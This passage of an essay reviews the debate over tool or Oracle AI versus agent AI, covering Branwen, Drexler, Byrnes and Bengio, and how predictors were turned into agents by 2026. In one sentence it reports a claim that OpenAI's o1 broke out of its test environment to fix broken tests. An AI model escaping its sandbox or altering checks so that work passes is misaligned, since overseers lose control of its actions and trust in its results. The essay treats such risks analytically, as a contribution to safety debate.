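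The human check may also become less useful. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the other human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Drexler agreed that speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as aiming missiles or trading shares. He expected them to keep strategic decisions, where speed matters less and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. He pointed out that the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for an immediate response. The distinction is sensible,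 but a manager who approves 200 excellent suggestions a day may be exercising little judgment.

Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the value of choosing one's own data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a material cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 of them to find it to within a degree. A system that chooses each test can start at 500, see whether the material cracks, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests.

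Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when action is useless. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, illustrates the advantage. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

The argument is too broad, however. Branwen counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on, or how long to keep computing, as a kind of action. Every language model with attention layers does the first, even one that has only ever predicted text. Such choices can improve answers without any goal in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they respond to the worry that agents would outcompete Scientist AI. They would let the system search databases or use other tools only to reduce its error on the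 current question, and would use prediction accuracy to score any learned component that picks the tools. Their paper doesn't design such a system.

Steven Byrnes replied to Branwen in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019). He assumed that the technical problem of building a safe Oracle had been solved, and asked only whether competition would make such an Oracle pointless. If the Oracle wasn't capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one, or how to build a safe agent. He also argued that every safe design would have a more powerful unsafe rival, so people would eventually have to agree on a limit, and Oracles were a good place to set it. A rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside inspectors might be able to check it. It would be much harder to agree on how cautious an agent has to be. A rogue employee might also find it easier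 to delete an agent's safety code than to turn an Oracle into an agent.

Commenters doubted that the limit was so clear. One pointed out that people can remain formally in charge without making much difference, and expected a company that had gained from each upgrade to insist that the next one was still narrow AI and therefore outside the ban. Byrnes conceded that his argument would be moot if nobody could enforce any limit. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

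### What had happened by late 2026

People started turning predictors into agents almost as soon as capable predictors existed. OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, in June 2020. Within a few weeks, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Branwen later wrote, in an addition to the 2016 essay, that the idea of a tool containing dangerous planners had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 showed how well a predictor could imitate agents.

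Developers then began to train for agency directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how a language model can serve as the policy of a reinforcement learning agent. A programmer writes the current situation into the prompt and treats the model's answer as the action. The forward pass can stay the same as in an Oracle, but a different program receives the output and training rewards different results.

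*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a shift from models that produce a single good response to models that plan, use tools and remember over many steps, and *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes passive responders becoming proactive agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The page also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

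West tried to judge the old predictions in April 2023, when chatbots were new and few people used agents. West credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. One commenter on West's Effective Altruism Forum post thought both sides had been "fairly wrong". The commenter thought AI had become far more general than supporters of tools would have predicted, and was surprised that it was extremely non-agentic.

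Another commenter expected agents by default, and would admit to having been very wrong if the most advanced systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn as they went. The concession would not apply if this was because people had coordinated to slow down. The five years end in 2028, but the result is already fairly clear. OpenAI's agents, for example, finish many research tasks of several hours without help. Learning during use has changed least, since most companies still keep the weights fixed.

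Branwen's economic argument has therefore held up well, but the argument about intelligence has held up less well. Branwen expected predicting existing text to produce inferior systems, but it gave language models most of their general knowledge and their ability to follow a plain request. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at long tasks, just as self-play had improved AlphaGo. Karnofsky was right that a very general system could start out as a predictor, but developers had strong reasons not to leave it as one. Drexler's forecast about strategic decisions also holds for now, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which systems to release.

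This history makes it more important for anyone building an Oracle today to check for learned goals. The obvious starting point is a leading model, which its developers have probably already trained to act by rewarding it for results. Taking away its tools and letting it only answer questions would restrict what it can do, but would not remove any goals it had learned. To avoid this, a builder could start from an earlier checkpoint that had only learned to predict text, but would lose the abilities that later training added.
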